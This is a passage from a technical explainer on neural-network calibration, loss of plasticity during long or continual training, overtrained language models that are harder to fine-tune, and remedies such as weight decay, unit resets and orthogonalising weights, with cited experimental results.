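Matching each target to the right moment seems to matter for new tasks. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, expected calibration error (ECE) was higher for both models on all three unfamiliar tests. On GPQA, the larger model's ECE was 0.143 instead of 0.025. The swap made little difference to the smaller model on maths, so a test on familiar problems alone could have missed the effect.

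### Poor calibration and rigidity

Poor calibration is mostly a separate failure from rigidity. Temperature scaling can cut a classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) to a sixth without changing any of its predicted labels, so a high ECE can't be evidence that those labels are too narrow or too slow to change. Overconfidence doesn't imply loss of plasticity either, since the overconfident models in the CALIBER experiments learned much better calibration in 500 training steps.

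The two failures can still have a common cause. Correctness-only reinforcement learning can narrow a model's answers through entropy collapse, and it also removes most of the variation in the model's confidence. In the GPQA tests, AUROC after correctness-only training was 0.503 for both model sizes, so stated confidence was almost unrelated to correctness. If stated confidence counts as a model output, this is a form of excessive invariance, because the confidence stays the same when the answer's reliability changes.

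A well-calibrated model can also be rigid. When Tan and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, with no added reward for correct answers, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset. A model that always answers wrongly and reports a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated, but it no longer gives the correct answers it once could.

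## Why long-trained networks learn less from new data

Loss of plasticity, where long training leaves a network worse at learning new data, is easy to confuse with forgetting. Suppose the developers of the pet classifier train it only on birds for a month. It has forgotten if it can no longer tell cats from dogs, and it has lost plasticity if it now needs twice as many photos to learn about fish as it would have before. Fixing one problem can worsen the other. For example, replacing all the weights with random ones fully restores plasticity but erases everything the network has learned.

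### Measuring the ability to learn

The usual test is called a probe. At intervals, researchers copy the network, train each copy on the same new task for a fixed number of steps, and then discard it. They compare the copies' learning curves, which show how fast the loss on held-out data fell.

The area under a learning curve summarises it in one number, and a smaller area means faster learning. If the average loss during the probe was 3.00 early in training and 3.06 much later, the area has grown by 2%.

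Such a probe mixes two effects, because earlier training can also teach things that help with the new task. A network that has learned French may start Vietnamese with an advantage that hides some loss of plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, avoid much of this by using an arbitrary task. The copy has to fit its own current outputs plus random offsets, so every copy starts with about the same loss. Their score is:

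plasticity = (loss before the probe − loss after it) / loss before the probe

The score is the fraction by which training reduces the loss. If the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.05, the score is 0.9. If a later copy of the network only gets from 0.50 to 0.30, its score is 0.4. The score measures how well a network can fit new training data. A network can fit that data by memorising it and still do badly on examples it wasn't trained on, so some researchers also test accuracy on those.

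### Thousands of tasks in a row

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of small tasks made from ImageNet, each of which was to tell two of its 1,000 classes apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear model or worse, whatever the learning rate. The later tasks were no harder, so the networks had become worse at learning.

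In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting could not explain a drop in accuracy. For comparison, the researchers trained new networks from scratch on the same classes. The long-trained network was more accurate than the new ones at first, fell behind after 40 classes, and was 5% less accurate once it had all 100.

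The most dramatic failure was in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every attempt. Its surroundings had not changed, but its behaviour changes during training, and so does the data it learns from.

### Eight languages and a Vietnamese probe

These were small networks trained on artificial problems. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran a similar test on language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers. The models trained on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, and then started again with English. Some runs lasted 48 cycles. To measure how well the models could still learn, the researchers trained them on 5 billion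 tokens of Vietnamese. They reset the optimiser at the start of every language, so gradient averages left over from the previous language could not have caused the decline in learning.

At first, training on other languages helped. The area under the Vietnamese curve shrank by up to 0.5% in the 53-million-parameter model and by more than 1.5% in the largest. The area then began to grow in every model. The table shows when each model passed its best point, counting each 5-billion-token block of one language as a task. The last column gives values calculated with the formula the researchers fitted to these results.

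| Parameters | Best point, in tasks | In tokens | Formula, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 30 billion | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 30 billion | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 80 billion | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 90 billion | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 270 billion | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 270 billion | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 310 billion | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 590 billion | 138 |

The formula is:

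onset in tasks = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × (number of parameters)^0.83

Doubling a model's size therefore multiplies the onset by about 1.8. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale postpones the problem, but with diminishing returns. The evidence for the delay is good, but the evidence for diminishing returns is weaker. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so the data from these eight models can't rule out an exponent of 1, which would make the onset proportional to size.

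The 27-million-parameter model passed its best point after 80 billion tokens, but it didn't become slower at learning Vietnamese than it had been after the first cycle until 320 billion. The effects are also small, and none resembles the robot's collapse. In the same model, changing which single language came before Vietnamese altered the area by up to 2%.

The researchers also trained the three models with up to 27 million parameters on a constant mixture of all eight languages. Each eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, so loss of plasticity doesn't require a change of task. The constant mixture did delay the loss. The 27-million-parameter model became slower than at its first probe after 475 billion tokens, instead of 320 billion.

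### What might be going wrong inside

**Inactive units.** A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input has a gradient of zero, so no error can change its incoming weights. For example, a unit that computes 2x − 5 and replaces negative results with zero always outputs zero if x is between 0 and 1, so even a surprising new example with x = 0.9 doesn't change its weights. In the robot experiment, most units became inactive. Language models usually have smoother units that seldom output exactly zero, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted units whose activity was at most 1% of their layer's average. In one layer of the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units met this definition. In the 12-million-parameter model, which lost more plasticity, the share of such units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, but learning continued to get worse.

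Weights tend to grow during long training. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 1 by only 1%. In networks that rescale their signals at every layer, the effect of a step depends on this relative change, so a new example has less effect once the weights are large. But the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. In the 53-million-parameter language model, weights grew during the first seven cycles while the model was still getting better at learning Vietnamese. In the 106-million-parameter model, they shrank between cycles 8 and 20 while the model was getting worse at it.

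**Loss of feature rank.** The rank of a layer's features is roughly the number of independent things its units detect. If 500 units all respond to blue sky, they carry about as much information as one. The network then has difficulty learning a new task that depends on beak shape, because later layers receive nearly the same input from photos with different beaks. Dohare and colleagues found that rank fell as their networks lost plasticity, and that the best remedy kept it high. But Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that strong weight decay roughly halved the rank of some attention matrices and still made language models better at learning new tasks. A weight matrix's rank isn't the same as the rank of the features, but the result shows that a lower rank somewhere in the network need not be harmful.

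**Sharp loss surfaces.** Sharpness measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. For a single weight w with loss ½hw², the sharpness is h, and one step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 5, each step halves w. With h = 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so it overshoots the minimum by more each time. Training is stable only if h is below 2/η. If long training on old data leaves a network with a sharp loss on new data, developers have to choose between unstable training and a learning rate so small that the network learns everything else slowly.

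Inactive units, low feature rank and sharpness may not be separate causes but symptoms of weights that are far from orthogonal. An orthogonal layer passes on signals in every direction at equal strength. *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that bringing each layer's weights closer to orthogonal limits sharpness, evens out the activity of the units and keeps the feature rank high.

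Most of the evidence for all four causes is correlational. Experiments with remedies are more convincing, because researchers change something and plasticity improves, but a remedy usually affects several possible causes at once. In reinforcement learning, failure can also have a different explanation, because an agent learns partly from its own estimates of future reward, and these can become unstable. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that this instability, rather than a gradual loss of plasticity, was the main reason for failure in their hardest noisy tasks.

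### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Developers also have the more practical worry that more pretraining could make a language model harder to adapt. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was about 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on ordinary reasoning tests, which put it roughly level with a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such reversal up to 3 trillion tokens.

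Both results are consistent with the formula from the Vietnamese probes, which puts the onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Springer and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, which would be past the onset. But this extrapolates the formula to a model 25 times larger than any Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained, and the two teams measured different things.

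Much of what Springer and colleagues found is closer to forgetting. They pretrained small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate did the same. A simplified linear model suggests why. Such a network learns strong features first and weak ones later, and each feature it learns gives noise something else to damage. Learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss after the noise by at least:

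(c − σ) × σ

Here c grows with the size of the network and the amount of noise. If c is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 can lower the loss by up to 3, but one of strength 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06. Past a certain point, further pretraining adds only features that raise the loss overall once the weights are disturbed.

A later paper, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026), attributes much of the effect to the learning rate. Developers normally lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, so the saved versions of OLMo-1B differed in learning rate as well as in number of training tokens. Lowering the learning rate, η, also raises the limit on sharpness, 2/η. Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this limit from 20 to 200, so a network can settle at a much sharper point, and an ordinary fine-tuning step may then move it far from that point.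 The paper reports sharpness estimates for five language models during pretraining. In the two whose developers had held the learning rate constant for most of training, sharpness stayed flat during that period and rose steeply when the rate began to fall. In one of these, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

The timing is persuasive, though the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove causation. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the idea in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The amount of pretraining probably still matters, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in every run of their small models, and the longer runs were more fragile.

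According to Rofin and colleagues, overtrained models learn new features and lose old ones more readily. That makes them fragile, which is nearly the opposite of rigid. It also can't fully explain the results of the Vietnamese probes, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up and still found slower learning. Overtraining and loss of plasticity are therefore probably separate problems, although some researchers treat them as one.

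### Gradual and abrupt change

Most experiments on plasticity switch tasks suddenly, which is when an ideal learner would respond fastest. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether the suddenness itself reduces plasticity. In one experiment, a small network was trained to memorise random labels for images of digits, and each task assigned new labels. With sudden switches, its accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks.

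The researchers then made the label changes gradual. They blended each old label into an even spread over all ten digits, and then blended that into the new label. With steps of 2%, accuracy stayed close to perfect for most of the run. Steps of 50% helped only partly. Gradually replacing old examples with new ones also preserved learning in a text task, where a small language model had to learn a new cipher each time.

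Liu and Mou also proved that gradient descent can follow a good solution as it moves if each change is small enough. The proof assumes that the loss around the solution is shaped like a smooth bowl and that each change only slightly stretches or rotates it. Real changes in data may not meet these assumptions.

Softer labels, as well as slower change, may have helped to preserve plasticity in the digit experiment. Blending the labels through an even spread penalises confidence, since the network has to become unsure of its old answers before it learns new ones. The cipher experiment doesn't have this complication, so gradual change probably does help by itself.

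Tests with abrupt switches therefore exaggerate how quickly a network would lose plasticity in a slowly changing world. But small language models also lost plasticity on a data mixture that never changed, so the problem can occur without abrupt switches.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to keep the weights small. Weight decay does this, and a variant called Shrink and Perturb also adds a little random noise. On the ImageNet tasks, both largely prevented the decline, and with weight decay the networks were still improving after 5,000 tasks. In the robot experiment, weight decay reduced the collapse but made the weights too small for the robot to settle on a good way of walking. Liu and Mou found that weight decay kept a large image network learning almost perfectly but did not help the small one that memorised digits.

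Han, Bordt and colleagues measured the trade-off in language models with up to 4 billion parameters. They pretrained a model of about 1 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens with different weight-decay settings. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621 and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 61% to 60%, but this model did best after fine-tuning on six kinds of reasoning task. A setting of 1.0 raised the loss to 2.706 and cut accuracy to 56%, yet after fine-tuning this model still beat the one with the usual setting. The fine-tuning results are final scores, so part of the gain may come from better initial features rather than faster learning.

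Partial resets go further and replace some of what the network has learned. Dohare and colleagues call their version continual backpropagation:

1. The program keeps a running score for each unit, based on how active it is and how large its outgoing weights are.
2. Every so often, it picks the unit with the lowest score, ignoring units it has recently replaced.
3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the network's outputs barely change.
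4. Ordinary training then finds a use for the fresh unit.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the program replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 steps. This eliminated the 5% gap between the long-trained network and one trained from scratch. But in image tests by Han, Park and colleagues, methods that reset single units did poorly overall.

FIRE, the method those researchers propose, adjusts all the weights at once. Before new data arrive, it replaces each layer's weights with the nearest orthogonal ones. For example, if a layer doubles signals in one direction and cuts those in another to a fifth, FIRE makes it pass on both at equal strength. An unfamiliar input that falls mostly in the weakened direction then affects the next layer as strongly as one in the other direction. The procedure adds less than 1% to training time. In a small GPT model that moved from Wikipedia articles to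 a broader mixture of text, FIRE gave better results than continuing to train without adjusting the weights, while resetting all the weights gave worse results. The researchers assumed that developers still have the old data to train on, so the method may cause more forgetting when those data are unavailable.

Full resets can work in reinforcement learning because an agent can relearn quickly from its stored experience. Bordne and Biedenkapp reset all of an agent's networks every 200,000 steps. This improved learning on their two harder control tasks, and the relative advantage grew as they added noise to the agent's observations. The noise itself sped up the loss of plasticity on harder tasks but sometimes helped to preserve it on easier ones.

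### Rigidity without a penalty on unusual inputs

These networks became worse at learning even though nobody trained them to ignore unusual inputs. So if a model trained with a robust loss or clipped gradients learns slowly after long training, the loss or clipping may not be the cause, because the same network might have slowed down just as much without it. Testing this requires a second network with the same data, size and training time, but without the robust loss or clipping.

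Results for weight decay, the penalty that researchers have tested most thoroughly here, are evidence against the claim. Weight decay tends to make a network less sensitive to changes in its input, since smaller weights pass on smaller differences, yet it usually preserves plasticity, the network's ability to learn from new data. It can still lower accuracy on rare examples. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, strong weight decay stopped networks from combining characters they had seen only once.

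One finding slightly supports the claim. Dohare and colleagues found that Adam made the loss of plasticity worse, and Adam weakens the training steps in which rare outputs appear. But Adam also changes much else about training, and their ImageNet networks lost plasticity when trained using SGD with momentum. Dropout and normalisation, which don't single out rare examples, also made the loss of plasticity worse.

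None of these experiments isolated the effect of limiting the influence of unusual examples, so whether such a limit speeds up the loss of plasticity remains open. Developers could test this on small models with fairly little compute. They would train pairs of networks that are identical except that one network's loss discards surprising examples or caps their influence. At regular intervals, they would copy both networks and train the copies on the same unfamiliar language. The copies would have to be trained with an ordinary loss, because a cap also slows learning in networks that have kept their plasticity.
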